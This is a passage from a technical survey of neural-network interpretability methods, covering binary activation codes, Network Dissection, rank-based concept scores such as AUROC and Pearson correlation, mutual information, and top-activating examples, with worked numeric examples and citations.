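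In the two-unit network, suppose the input is a pair of numbers (u, v), with a = ReLU(u) and b = ReLU(v). The lines u = 0 and v = 0 divide the plane into four quarters. The output is 2u + 0.1v where the code is 11, 2u where it is 10, 0.1v where it is 01, and zero where it is 00. Inputs x1 and x4 share the code 11, so the same formula gives both of their outputs, 3 and 6.5. Different codes can also have the same formula, since a unit with zero outgoing weights changes the code without changing the output.

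The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of bits in which they differ. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off at a flat boundary, which a straight line crosses at most once. The Hamming distance is therefore the number of boundaries that separate two inputs, as Chaudhari and Moura (2026) point out in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*. The codes of x2 and x3 are 10 and 01, so a straight line between these inputs crosses both boundaries.

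In deeper networks, a later unit's boundary can bend, so a straight line can cross it more than once. For example, a network could have one input u, two units p = ReLU(u) and q = ReLU(u − 1) in the first hidden layer, and one unit g = ReLU(p − 2q − 0.5) in the second. As u increases, the code changes as follows.

| u | Code (p, q, g) | Hamming distance from the first code |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 000 | 0 |
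| 0 to 0.5 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 101 | 2 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 111 | 3 |
| Above 1.5 | 110 | 2 |

The input moves steadily away from its starting point, but at the end the Hamming distance falls from 3 to 2. In *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025) call this folding and show that it requires at least two hidden layers. To measure it, they divide the largest Hamming distance from the start by the total number of bit changes along the path, then subtract the result from 1, which here gives 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. In networks trained on handwritten digits, they found that larger networks had similar folding values to smaller ones but folded a larger share of the paths between different digits. They note that neighbouring regions in deep networks can differ by more than one bit.

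Folding contradicts a claim by Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding*, that the Hamming distance is the smallest number of linear regions one must traverse between two inputs. The first and last codes in the table are a distance of 2 apart, but every route between them crosses four boundaries. Park and colleagues also use only the last layer's code, which does not identify a linear region in a deep network. For example, unit g is on at both u = 0.75 and u = 1.25, but it rises with u at one point and falls at the other.

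Neither problem undermines their proposed training method, which pushes the codes of different images apart. They do this because a linear classifier on top of the network cannot express a nonlinear relationship among inputs that share a linear region.

The number of distinct codes can also differ between networks that perform equally well. Shepeleva and colleagues trained the image classifier VGG16 on handwritten digits with two learning rates. The final accuracies were indistinguishable, but the number of regions containing correctly classified inputs changed differently during training. The researchers suggest using such counts to measure network quality, although this experiment does not show that either count is better.

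### Network Dissection

The best-known use of a quantile threshold is Network Dissection, a method for finding which visual concept a unit detects. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled images with labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. A unit in a convolutional network produces a map of activations, one for each location in the image. The method has four steps:

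1. Collect the unit's activations at all locations in all images, and find the threshold that only the top 0.5% exceed.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the concept labels by interpolating between neighbouring values.
3. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. These pixels form the unit's mask.
4. Compare the mask with the pixels labelled with each concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in either, summed over the images.

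Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector of its highest-scoring concept if the IoU is above 0.04. The activation threshold used to make the mask comes from the unit's own activations, so a unit with tiny activations can qualify as easily as one with huge activations. Scaling a unit's activations doesn't change its mask, because the interpolated values and the threshold are multiplied by the same factor. Other increasing transformations can change the mask slightly. For example, the midpoint between activations of 0 and 10 is 5, which is below a threshold of 6. If the activations are squared before interpolation, the midpoint between 0 and 100 is 50, which is above the new threshold of 36.

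The IoU cut-off of 0.04 is a free choice, and a low one. If a mask and a concept cover the same number of pixels, they reach it when about 8% of each overlaps. But if each covered 0.5% of the pixels at random, the expected IoU would be about 0.0025, so the cut-off is 16 times chance. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the order of the networks they compared. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) uses the same two cut-offs.

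Fixing the mask at 0.5% of activations also limits which concepts can score well. A concept that covers 20% of the pixels cannot have an IoU above 0.005/0.2 = 0.025, even if the whole mask lies inside it. Every pixel has one of eleven colour labels, so a colour covers about 9% of pixels on average. At that size the highest possible IoU is about 0.055, and any colour covering more than 12.5% of the pixels would fail the 0.04 test.

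Human judgements give the labels some support. Bau and colleagues showed raters the image patches that most strongly activated each unit of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. Raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of human-written labels for the last convolutional layer, compared with 37% and 82% for the first. The test covered only units whose human-written labels had satisfied a first group of raters. A matching mask also does not establish that the network uses the unit to recognise the concept, as *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* points out.

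### Codes with three levels

Two thresholds keep more information than one. Garcia-Gasulla, Moreno and colleagues (2017), in *An Out-of-the-box Full-network Embedding for Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted to combine units from every layer of VGG16 into one description of an image, but the units' activations had very different ranges. They averaged each convolutional unit's activations over the image, leaving 12,416 values per image, and standardised each value over the training images. They then replaced values below −0.25 with −1, values above 0.15 with 1, and the rest with 0. The values −1, 0 and 1 mark a unit as unusually low, typical or unusually high for that dataset.

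Because of the standardising, these codes are invariant to per-unit scaling but, like the threshold at the mean, not to every increasing transformation.

Discarding the sizes raised classification accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points on average. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the standardised values and on the three-level codes for eight image datasets. The codes were more accurate on five datasets, equal on one and slightly worse on two. The largest gain was on textures, where accuracy rose from 68.6% to 72.3%. Training on the codes was also 20 to 100 times faster. The researchers attribute the improvement to less noise and a simpler space. All the classifiers used one default setting, so tuning might have narrowed the gap.

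They chose the thresholds by comparing units that earlier work had identified as characteristic of a class with units that were not. The best values were similar on three datasets, between 0.14 and 0.20 for the upper threshold and between −0.24 and −0.23 for the lower. The right choice still depends on the purpose. *Building Graph Representations of Deep Vector Embeddings* (2017) uses thresholds of −2 and 2 in the same scheme to obtain sparser codes. If standardised activations followed a normal distribution, about 84% of the entries would be non-zero with the original thresholds and about 5% with the stricter ones.

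### Binary intrinsic dimension

Codes can also replace activations in measures of how many directions a layer uses. The previous section showed that these measures can depend on a single token with large activations. *Unsupervised detection of semantic correlations in big data* (Acevedo, Rodriguez and Laio, 2024) uses the Hamming distances between codes to estimate a dataset's intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent variables needed to describe it.

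The idea is that redundant bits spread the distances out. With 100 independent fair bits, two random codes differ in 50 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If the 100 bits are really ten independent bits copied ten times each, the average is still 50, but the standard deviation is about 16. For N independent fair bits, the probability of a distance r is

P(r) = C(N, r) / 2^N,

where C(N, r) is the number of ways to choose r bits from N. Acevedo and colleagues replace N by d(r) = d₀ + d₁r, add a constant to normalise the probabilities, and fit d₀ and d₁ to the observed distances, usually the smaller ones. They report d₀ as the binary intrinsic dimension. Because it depends only on the codes, it is invariant to per-unit scaling.

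They first checked the method on simulated magnets made of independent blocks, for which the dimension should be proportional to the number of bits. With only 2,500 samples, the estimate stayed at about 0.805 per bit as the number of bits increased from 10,000 to one million. They then applied the method to two kinds of neural network.

In ResNet-18, a ReLU image classifier, they took a crop of each image, enlarged it to full size, and recorded which units were above zero after each block. The dimension rose with crop size and then levelled off, with the plateau starting at smaller crops in later layers. It did not level off for images assembled from unrelated patches. They interpret the plateau as the point where a larger crop adds nothing new about the image's content.

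For text, they took the signs of the activations at all tokens of a passage in Pythia, a small language model. In the last layer, the dimension per bit fell as passages grew longer, roughly in proportion to the number of tokens raised to the power −0.42, which means that later tokens added less independent information. When they joined 150 tokens from one text to 150 from another, the decline stopped at the join, where the content became unrelated. They found no qualitative difference with another model, OPT, on different text.

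To test whether one bit was too coarse, they also used two bits per activation, with cuts at −σ, 0 and σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the whole layer. The dimension per bit declined with the same power. This is evidence that the trend does not depend on one encoding, but the two-bit code has two weaknesses. Because all units share σ, the code is invariant to scaling all units together but not to scaling them separately. Its Hamming distances also do not follow the order of the activations. The four levels, from lowest to highest, are 00, 01, 10 and 11, so the two levels on either side of zero differ in both bits, while the lowest and third differ in only one.

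Two estimators that use the real-valued activations showed the same plateau for images. For text, they gave much steeper declines, with powers of −0.70 and −0.89, and one of them did not detect the join between texts. The trends in the binary dimension are therefore better supported than its exact values.

### How often a unit fires

The simplest statistic of a code is a unit's firing frequency, the share of inputs on which its bit is 1. With a threshold at zero, this frequency is invariant to per-unit scaling. Both a and b fire on three of the four inputs, whatever their scales. The average percentage of zeros, a score for pruning ReLU units, is 100% minus the firing frequency.

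Comparing how often a unit fires on each class gives a simple measure of selectivity. If x1 and x3 are again dogs and x2 and x4 are cats, b fires on both dogs and one cat, and a fires on one dog and both cats. A quantile threshold makes every unit fire equally often overall, so only the differences between classes are informative.

The firing frequency f also limits how much a bit can reveal about the input. That limit is the entropy

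−f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f).

The entropy of a unit's on-or-off code is one bit when the unit fires on half of the inputs and zero when it fires on all or none. At the 0.5% firing frequency used in Network Dissection, it is about 0.045 bits. Firing frequency does not measure importance. Units a and b fire equally often, but silencing a lowers the output by 3 on average, while silencing b lowers it by 0.875.

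### Information that the code discards

The size of a change does not determine whether a bit flips. If b rises from 0 to 0.001, its bit flips but the output of the two-unit network changes by only 0.0001. If b then rises to 20, its bit stays at 1 while the output increases by 2. The bits of units close to their thresholds are therefore unstable. Chaudhari and Moura studied a wide layer in which training changes only the biases. They prove that, with high probability, the number of bits that flip for any training input grows no faster than the square root of the layer's width. Making the layer four times as wide doubles this bound, so it halves the bound on the share of bits that flip.

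A unit that is on for every input adds nothing to the Hamming distance between codes, even if the size of its activation carries useful information. This helps when a language model has a unit with a large, nearly constant offset, because the offset no longer makes all tokens look alike. But the code also discards the unit's smaller variations. A threshold at the unit's median would recover some of them, though the code would then lose the ReLU code's link to linear regions.

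Every bit also counts equally, however little its unit affects the output. Suppose we replace b with ten identical copies, each with an outgoing weight of 0.01, which leaves the output unchanged on every input. Before the change, the code of x1 differed from the codes of x2 and x3 by one bit each. Now it differs from the code of x2 by ten bits and from the code of x3 by one. A Hamming distance is therefore invariant to rescaling, but duplicating units can greatly increase it without changing the function.

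Counting every bit equally is correct in the network Chaudhari and Moura study, where every outgoing weight has the same size. They show that, because of this, the Hamming distance between two inputs is proportional to the squared distance between the inputs' gradients with respect to the biases. With unequal weights, one could multiply each bit by the unit's standard deviation times the size of its outgoing weight. Rescaling a unit doesn't change this product, and ten copies of b together count as much as the original. In the two-unit network, the bit of a would be multiplied by 2.24 and the bit of b by 0.74.

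### Dependence on the axes

Binary codes depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the two-unit data by 45 degrees replaces a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. The codes become 11, 10, 11 and 11, so x3 now has the same code as x1 and x4.

A random rotation also removes the protection against large units. The projections of two vectors onto a random direction have different signs with probability φ/π, where φ is the angle between the vectors. Chaudhari and Moura use this fact for layers with random weights. After a random rotation, the expected Hamming distance therefore reflects the angle between the original vectors, which the largest units determine. The expected share of differing bits rises from 25% to 98% for tokens p and q, and falls from 75% to 2% for p and r.

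Bau and colleagues found a similar dependence in practice when they applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and repeated Network Dissection. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, although reversing the rotation before the next layer would leave the network's outputs unchanged. Smaller rotations reduced the number less. They conclude that individual units are more interpretable than random directions.

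Godfrey and colleagues link this result to the symmetries of ReLU. Rotation reduced the share of interpretable units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but not in a modified ResNet-50 or in ConvNeXt, another image classifier. The ordinary ResNet-50 applies ReLU after adding the residual connection, while the other two have no activation function at that point. The architecture therefore gives a reason to read codes unit by unit in hidden ReLU layers. This reason does not apply to the sign codes that Acevedo and colleagues computed for the layers of language models, because a transformer's residual stream allows rotations.

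### Codes for GELU and SwiGLU

A code with a threshold at zero is easy to compute for GELU. The function multiplies its input z by a positive probability, so its output is positive exactly when z is positive. In *The Space Between*, Lewandowski, Heinzl and colleagues (2025) use this split between positive and non-positive outputs to extend their folding measure to GELU and similar functions. They acknowledge that inputs with the same code then no longer form linear regions.

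The bit also means less for an individual unit. A ReLU unit whose bit is 0 contributes nothing to the next layer, but a GELU unit whose bit is 0 can output values as low as about −0.17. The GELU unit's behaviour also doesn't change abruptly at zero. GELU(−0.1) is about −0.046 and GELU(0.1) is about 0.054, so the unit responds to small changes at a similar rate on either side of zero. An analysis of a GELU network should therefore describe the bits as positive and non-positive, not as on and off, and check whether moving the threshold changes the conclusions. A quantile threshold remains valid if the aim is to find the inputs that activate a unit most.

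SwiGLU needs a further change, which is to take the bit from the sign of the gate's input instead of the sign of the channel's activation. The activation is the product of a gate and an up projection, so it is positive when both factors are positive and also when both are negative. Its sign also flips if the channel's up and down weights are both multiplied by −1, which leaves the network's output unchanged but turns a firing frequency of 30% into 70%. The sign of the gate's input avoids both problems because it records only the state of the gate and does not depend on the up or down weights.

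## Which rank-based measures are scale-invariant?

A rank code replaces each activation with its position in an ordering, such as second largest of four. Like a binary code, it discards the size of the activation, but it still separates strong responses from weak ones. Researchers rank inputs by one unit's activations, units by their activations on one input, and inputs by their distance from a chosen input. Only the ranking of inputs by one unit's activations is invariant to per-unit scaling.

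### What each ranking is invariant to

**Inputs within one unit.** Let h(x) be a unit's activation on input x, and let f be any increasing function. If h(x) > h(y), then f(h(x)) > f(h(y)), and equal activations stay equal, so applying f doesn't change the order of the inputs. This is why, in the first section's example, b ranked the inputs in the same order after it was divided by 20 or squared.

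The proof requires the same function for every input. A normalisation layer divides each input's vector by a different number, which can change the order. If we divide each vector in the example by its length, a falls from 3 to 0.51 on x4 and from 2 to 1 on x2, so x2 now ranks above x4. The factor must also be positive, because a negative factor reverses the order, as with the sign flip that SwiGLU channels allow.

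**Units within one input.** Ranking units by their activations on one input is invariant to common scaling, because applying the same increasing function to all the activations preserves their order. The ranking is not invariant to per-unit scaling. On x1, the activations are 1 for a and 10 for b in the original network, but 1 and 0.5 after we divide b by 20, which reverses the order. A list of the most active units for an input therefore depends on arbitrary scales in a ReLU or SwiGLU layer. Ranking the units by activation times outgoing weight avoids this. On x1, these products are 2 for a and 1 for b in both networks.

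Ranking units does limit the influence of one very large unit, because its rank can be no more extreme than first or last. For the tokens p, q and r from the section on uneven scales, the similarity was −0.998 between p and q and 0.998 between p and r. Ranking the four units within each token and correlating the ranks changes these values to −0.33 and 0.33. The order of the pairs is still wrong, but in a layer with hundreds of units, one unit's rank would matter much less.

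The ranking of an input's neighbours by Euclidean distance is invariant to common scaling, because multiplying all activations by the same positive factor multiplies every distance by that factor. Scaling units by different factors can change which neighbours are nearest.

| Ranking | Common scaling | Per-unit scaling | Any increasing transformation of each unit | A separate factor for each input |
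|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs within one unit | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Units within one input | yes | no | no | yes |
| Neighbours by Euclidean distance | yes | no | no | no |
| Neighbours by cosine similarity | yes | no | no | yes |

### AUROC, Spearman and Pearson

Scores that compare a unit with a concept usually rank inputs by that unit's activations alone. A unit's AUROC is the probability that a random input with the concept activates the unit more than a random input without the concept, with ties counting one half. Suppose x1 and x3 contain the concept and x2 and x4 do not. Unit b outputs 10 and 20 on the inputs with the concept and 0 and 5 on the others. Its output is higher for the input with the concept in all four pairs, so its AUROC is 1. Unit a's output is lower for that input in all four pairs, so its AUROC is 0 and it perfectly detects the concept's absence.

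Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation between the ranks of the activations and the ranks of the concept labels. It uses only the order of the activations, so it has the same invariance as AUROC.

Pearson correlation is also invariant to per-unit scaling, but for a different reason. It divides the covariance of activation and label by both standard deviations:

corr(sh, c) = s · cov(h, c) / (s · σ_h · σ_c) = corr(h, c).

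The factor s cancels, and so would any constant added to the activations, but the effect of squaring them would not. The table compares the scores for unit b and this concept.

| Score | Original | b ÷ 20 | b squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 12.5 | 0.625 | 237.5 |
| AUROC | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spearman | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Pearson | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.74 |

Pearson correlation uses the actual activations, so one huge input can dominate it. In the earlier CKA example with one large input, the Pearson correlation between the two units is 0.9995, while the Spearman correlation is 0.63.

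For a concept that is either present or absent, Spearman and AUROC are closely related. If a share γ of many inputs has the concept, no two activations are equal, and tied labels share their average rank, then

Spearman ≈ (2 · AUROC − 1) · √(3γ(1 − γ)).

The two scores therefore rank units in the same order for any one concept, but they can disagree across concepts. When 1% of inputs have the concept, even an AUROC of 1 gives a Spearman correlation of only 0.17, so Spearman favours common concepts.

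### Methods that label units by rank

INVERT labels a unit with the concept that has the highest AUROC. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) presents it as an alternative to Network Dissection that only needs labels for whole images rather than pixels. It can combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For a convolutional unit, it usually averages the activation map into one number per image before ranking the images. Multiplying the unit's activations by a positive factor multiplies every average by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same, but squaring the map before averaging could change it.

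Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on output units, whose correct labels are known. In three image classifiers, it identified the right class for 73% to 87% of the units, compared with 19% to 20% for Network Dissection. This comparison favours INVERT, because a classifier's output unit gives one number per image and Network Dissection is designed for maps. The methods were close on two segmentation models, whose outputs are maps: 98.8% against 95.1% on one model, and 95.2% for both methods on the other.

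AUROC is a rescaled Mann–Whitney statistic, so it can also be used to test for a significant difference between a unit's activations on inputs with and without a given concept. However, INVERT first searches for the best concept. Bykov and colleagues used 1,473 ImageNet classes and broader categories, so about 74 concepts would pass at the 5% level for a unit unrelated to all of them. A p-value for the best concept is too small if it ignores this search.

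The label also depends on which concepts are available. One unit of ResNet-18 received the label "African chameleon". When Bykov and colleagues added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, the best label became "Chinese text", with an AUROC of 0.99.

In another experiment, they combined units into new detectors. To detect a boathouse, for example, they took the minimum of the activations of a boat unit, a house unit and a lakeside unit. Taking a minimum compares different units on the same input, so rescaling one unit can change which has the lowest value. They therefore standardised each unit's activations and mapped them to values between 0 and 1 before taking the minimum.

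*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) labels units without human labels by using CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. One of its similarity functions, rank reorder, sorts a unit's activations into the order of CLIP's scores for a concept and compares the result with the original activations. The similarity is highest when the unit and CLIP rank the inputs in the same order. If CLIP ranks the inputs x1, x3, x4, x2 for some concept, reordering b's activations gives 20 on x1 and 10 on x3, whereas b actually outputs 10 on x1 and 20 on x3.

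Rank reorder uses the actual sizes of the unit's activations but only the order of CLIP's scores. The mismatch, measured by Euclidean distance, is 14.1 here and 0.71 after we divide b by 20. This division shrinks every concept's mismatch by the same factor, so the best label stays the same. Squaring the activations could change the best label, because it gives more weight to mistakes among the largest activations.

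*CLIP-Dissect* also reports that cosine similarity performed poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to inputs that do not activate the unit highly. Its soft WPMI function focuses on the most active images and lowers the score of concepts that CLIP finds in all kinds of images.

*CoSy* (2024) evaluates labels proposed by other methods. It generates images from the label and compares the unit's activations on them with its activations on ordinary images. One of its two scores is AUROC, and the other is based on the difference in means. A plain difference in means changes with the unit's scale, but dividing it by the unit's standard deviation would remove this dependence.

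### Two sanity checks

A scale-invariant score can still pick the wrong label. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 scores by corrupting the labels of a correct concept. In the missing-labels test, they randomly removed half of the labels, which imitates an explanation that is too specific. In the extra-labels test, they added the label to random inputs until it was twice as common, which imitates an explanation that is too general. A good score should fall in both tests.

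They ran the tests on units from vision and language models and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of the units in every test. For units with known concepts, they also checked whether each score ranks correct pairs of unit and concept above incorrect ones. The last column of the table gives this result, where 1 is a perfect ranking and random scores get close to 0.

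| Score | Units whose score fell with missing labels | Units whose score fell with extra labels | Ranking of correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.877 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| AUROC | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.757 |
| Difference in means | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.695 |
| Spearman | 64.1% | 49.2% | 0.085 |
| Share of top-activating inputs with the concept | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.672 |

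The percentages are for real units. Oikarinen and colleagues call the AUROC in this table "inverse AUC". Their plain "AUC" reverses the roles and measures how well the concept predicts whether the unit is highly active. It fails the extra-labels test instead.

AUROC fails the missing-labels test because of rare concepts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs show pets, and a unit outputs 1 for those photographs and 0 for the rest. The label "dog" fits 50 of the pet photographs, and "animal" fits all 100 of them and 100 others.

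| Label | AUROC | Difference in means | Pearson | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog (too specific) | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Animal (too general) | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.5 |

The 50 pets that are not dogs make up only 0.5% of the photographs without dogs, so they hardly affect the comparison. For a perfect unit whose concept has frequency γ, removing half of the labels lowers AUROC by γ/(4 − 2γ). The drop is 0.17 when half of the inputs have the concept and 0.00025 when one in a thousand does. In a real unit, noise can easily outweigh such a small drop.

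A unit can also have a high AUROC for a rare concept and still produce many false alarms. If 50 of 50,000 images contain the concept and the unit's AUROC is 0.99, then on average about 500 images without the concept activate the unit more strongly than a given image that contains it.

INVERT has this bias towards narrow labels. Bykov and colleagues found that the best unrestricted label was typically a single class with few images, so they let the user set a minimum share of images that the label must cover. For one unit of ResNet-18, the label "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" covered 0.3% of images with an AUROC of 0.96. A minimum of 1% led to a broader label about public transport and motor vehicles, which covered 1.6% with an AUROC of 0.82. The minimum counteracts the bias, but the method gives no rule for choosing it.

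Insensitivity to missing labels is useful for *CoSy* because the ordinary images in its comparison may contain the concept without being labeled. If 1% of them do, a perfect unit still has an AUROC of 0.995. Oikarinen and colleagues accept this advantage but warn against relying on such a score alone, because it cannot detect labels that are too specific.

Oikarinen and colleagues compute IoU with a quantile threshold, which marks a fixed share of the unit's activations, starting from the highest. Like AUROC, this IoU uses only the order of the inputs, but it passes both tests, so ranking itself does not cause AUROC's failure. One version of the area under the precision–recall curve also passes both tests. Another version, which ranks the inputs by the unit's activations, passed on real units but failed on simulated ones when half of the inputs had the concept.

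Spearman probably did poorly largely because of how Oikarinen and colleagues ranked ties. Their simulated units and labels take only the values 0 and 1. If tied values share their average rank, Spearman and Pearson are identical on such data. But at a concept frequency of 1%, removing half of the labels lowered Spearman by 0.008 and Pearson by 0.147. This implies that tied values received different ranks, which adds noise when nearly every input has the label 0. With average ranks, the formula that links Spearman to AUROC predicts a drop of about 29% in both tests for a rare concept, though Spearman would still favour common concepts.

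Pearson correlation performed best overall. Cosine similarity between activations and labels did almost as well, at 0.867, but it depends on the unit's mean activation. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of one set of concept units, cosine similarity's result fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the results of the other measures didn't change. The added constant has no functional meaning, because the next layer's biases could absorb it. Most units in the ranking test were output units or units trained to detect a concept, and Oikarinen and colleagues caution that ordinary hidden units may differ.

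### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about a concept. Its exact value stays the same under any one-to-one transformation of the activations, including every increasing function and a change of sign. In the two-unit example, a and b each determine the concept, so each has one bit of mutual information with it, although their AUROCs are 0 and 1.

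In practice, one has to estimate mutual information from a limited number of inputs, and the estimate can depend on scale even though mutual information itself does not. A simple estimator sorts the activations into bins and counts how often the concept occurs in each. The table gives the estimate for b in bits, with values on a boundary going into the upper bin.

| Bins | Original | b ÷ 20 | b squared |
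|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed width of 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two equal halves of the unit's range | 1 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Below and above the unit's median | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With fixed bins, all of b's activations fall into one bin after the division, and the estimate drops to zero. Bins set by each unit's range remove the effect of per-unit scaling, and quantile bins remove the effect of any increasing transformation.

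*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) searches TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, for units that respond to a single medical diagnosis. For each diagnosis, it ranks all the units by their mutual information with that diagnosis. A unit's surprisal is −log p, where p is the share of units whose mutual information is at least as high. Its selectivity for a diagnosis is its surprisal for that diagnosis divided by the sum of its surprisals for all diagnoses.

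Most units were neither salient nor selective. Knauer and Rodner selected the unit with the best compromise between surprisal and selectivity for each of four prediction tasks. Two of the four were statistically significant. One had a selectivity of 0.73 for congenital malformations.

The significance tests assume that values are independent and identically distributed, both for mutual information scores across units and for each unit's surprisals across diagnoses. Units in different layers and diagnoses in one hierarchy violate these assumptions, as Knauer and Rodner acknowledge. In the test based on ranks, the smallest possible p is 1/N for N units. With C diagnoses, the correction for multiple tests multiplies p by 2NC, so the corrected p is at least 2C. A high rank alone can therefore never be significant, and the outcome depends on selectivity.

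*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), a follow-up, drops the ranking and uses normalised mutual information directly. To test significance, it shuffles the diagnoses many times and counts how often a shuffled score is at least as high as the real one. It keeps all the diagnoses from a patient visit together, which preserves the relations among them. Fewer than 1% of units were significantly salient and selective.

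The shuffling test makes a weaker assumption, only that the samples are exchangeable, so that any reordering would be equally likely if activations and diagnoses were unrelated. The medical data may not fully meet this assumption, because the original training set has 353,150 visits by 182,588 patients, and repeat visits by the same patient probably resemble each other. Neither paper names its estimator of mutual information, so it is unclear whether the published scores are scale-invariant.

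### Nearest neighbours

Two measures compare whole layers using neighbour ranks. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two layers have in common, averaged over all inputs. Information imbalance from layer A to layer B is based on the rank, by distance in B, of each input's nearest neighbour in A. It is the average of these ranks multiplied by 2/N, where N is the number of inputs, and it can differ from the imbalance from B to A. For large N, it is close to 0 if neighbours in A are also neighbours in B, and about 1 if the layers are unrelated.

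The two directions can give different results. Suppose layer A represents only an object's colour, and layer B represents its colour and shape. Neighbours in B then tend to have similar colours and so to be close in A, but neighbours in A can have different shapes and so be far apart in B.

Both measures change under per-unit scaling. In the two-unit network, dividing b by 20 changes x4 from x1's nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance to its farthest. The other three inputs keep their nearest neighbours, so the mutual nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 is 0.75. The information imbalance from the original layer to the rescaled one is also 0.75, whereas an exact copy would give 0.5 with four inputs.

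Neighbour ranks reduce the influence of a single input with huge activations, which can dominate CKA. Such an input is far from all the others, so it appears in few of their neighbour lists. Neighbour ranks do not reduce the influence of a unit with huge activations, because that unit still determines most of the distances. Standardising each unit first would help. Replacing each activation with its rank within the unit would help too, and would also remove the effect of any other increasing transformation of that unit's activations. However, both methods make the result depend on the choice of axes.

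### Tied zeros and tiny differences

Many ReLU units are zero on most inputs, and a ranking cannot order these inputs. Suppose a unit fires on 10% of the inputs with a concept and never on inputs without it. The concept is present whenever the unit fires, but the unit's AUROC is only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, because 90% of the comparisons are ties between two zeros.

The treatment of ties matters here too. The formula that Bykov and colleagues give for INVERT gives ties no credit, so this unit would score 0.1, which looks far worse than chance. A unit that never fires would score 0. For sparse units, one should therefore check that the software counts each tie as one half.

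When there are no ties, a tiny difference in activation counts as much as a large one. If b were 9.99 on x4 instead of 5, it would still be higher on both inputs with the concept than on both inputs without it, so its AUROC would still be 1. If b were 10.01 on x4, it would be higher there than on x1 and the AUROC would fall to 0.75, although this change of 0.02 alters the network's output by only 0.002. If a unit's activation is close to zero on most inputs, rounding errors or noise may determine most of the ranks.

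### What top-activating examples miss

People often interpret a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most. This list depends only on how the unit's activations rank the inputs, so an increasing transformation of the unit doesn't change it. But people who check a label against the list measure only how many of the top inputs fit the label. If every top image shows a dog, "animal" scores as well as "dog". This score is the last one in the table of sanity checks, and it never fell when Oikarinen and colleagues added extra labels.

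Adding some random inputs does not solve the problem. Oikarinen and colleagues computed Pearson correlation on 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. With extra labels, the correlation fell for only 60.3% of the units, compared with 99.9% when they used all the inputs. They note that oversampling the top inputs is safe if one corrects for the unequal sampling.

The top inputs also account for little of what a unit does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*) set each channel of the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how the model's accuracy and loss changed on every image. They then ordered the images by the channel's activation and added up the sizes of these changes.

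| Images with the highest activations | Average share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 of 50,000 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

A top-15 image has almost nine times the effect of an average image, but 15 images are too few to account for much of the total. The effect is more concentrated in later layers. The top 2% of images account for 2.7% of the effect in the first layer and 13.6% in the last group of layers.

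Inputs with lower activations may also show a different concept from those with the highest activations. Neuron 136 in the last group of layers responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responds to dogs and similar animals. Methods that explain only the top activations missed this second response.

Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a unit as a weighted sum of several concepts and choose the weights to predict its activations on all images. They score a description by the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual activations on new images. For ResNet-50, their best version reached 0.38, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.12 for Network Dissection. A related model generated both the descriptions and the predictions, which may have raised their score, but their method still scored higher with a predictor from another model family.

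They also replaced the unit's activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the model's loss on each image. They first fitted a multiplier and a constant to the predictions, so the unit's scale does not affect the result. Always predicting the mean activation scores 0, and a perfect prediction scores 1. Their descriptions averaged 0.07, and the earlier methods averaged at most 0.02.

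## Do learned features improve when they are forced to be on or off?

A unit that responds to both skiing and dogs is hard to describe with one concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for cleaner features than the units themselves. It is a small network trained on a layer's activations x. Its encoder computes a large number of features h, and its decoder rebuilds x by adding up learned vectors, one per feature, each multiplied by the feature's activation. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard form:

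h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), x̂ = W_D h + b_D,

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i h_i.

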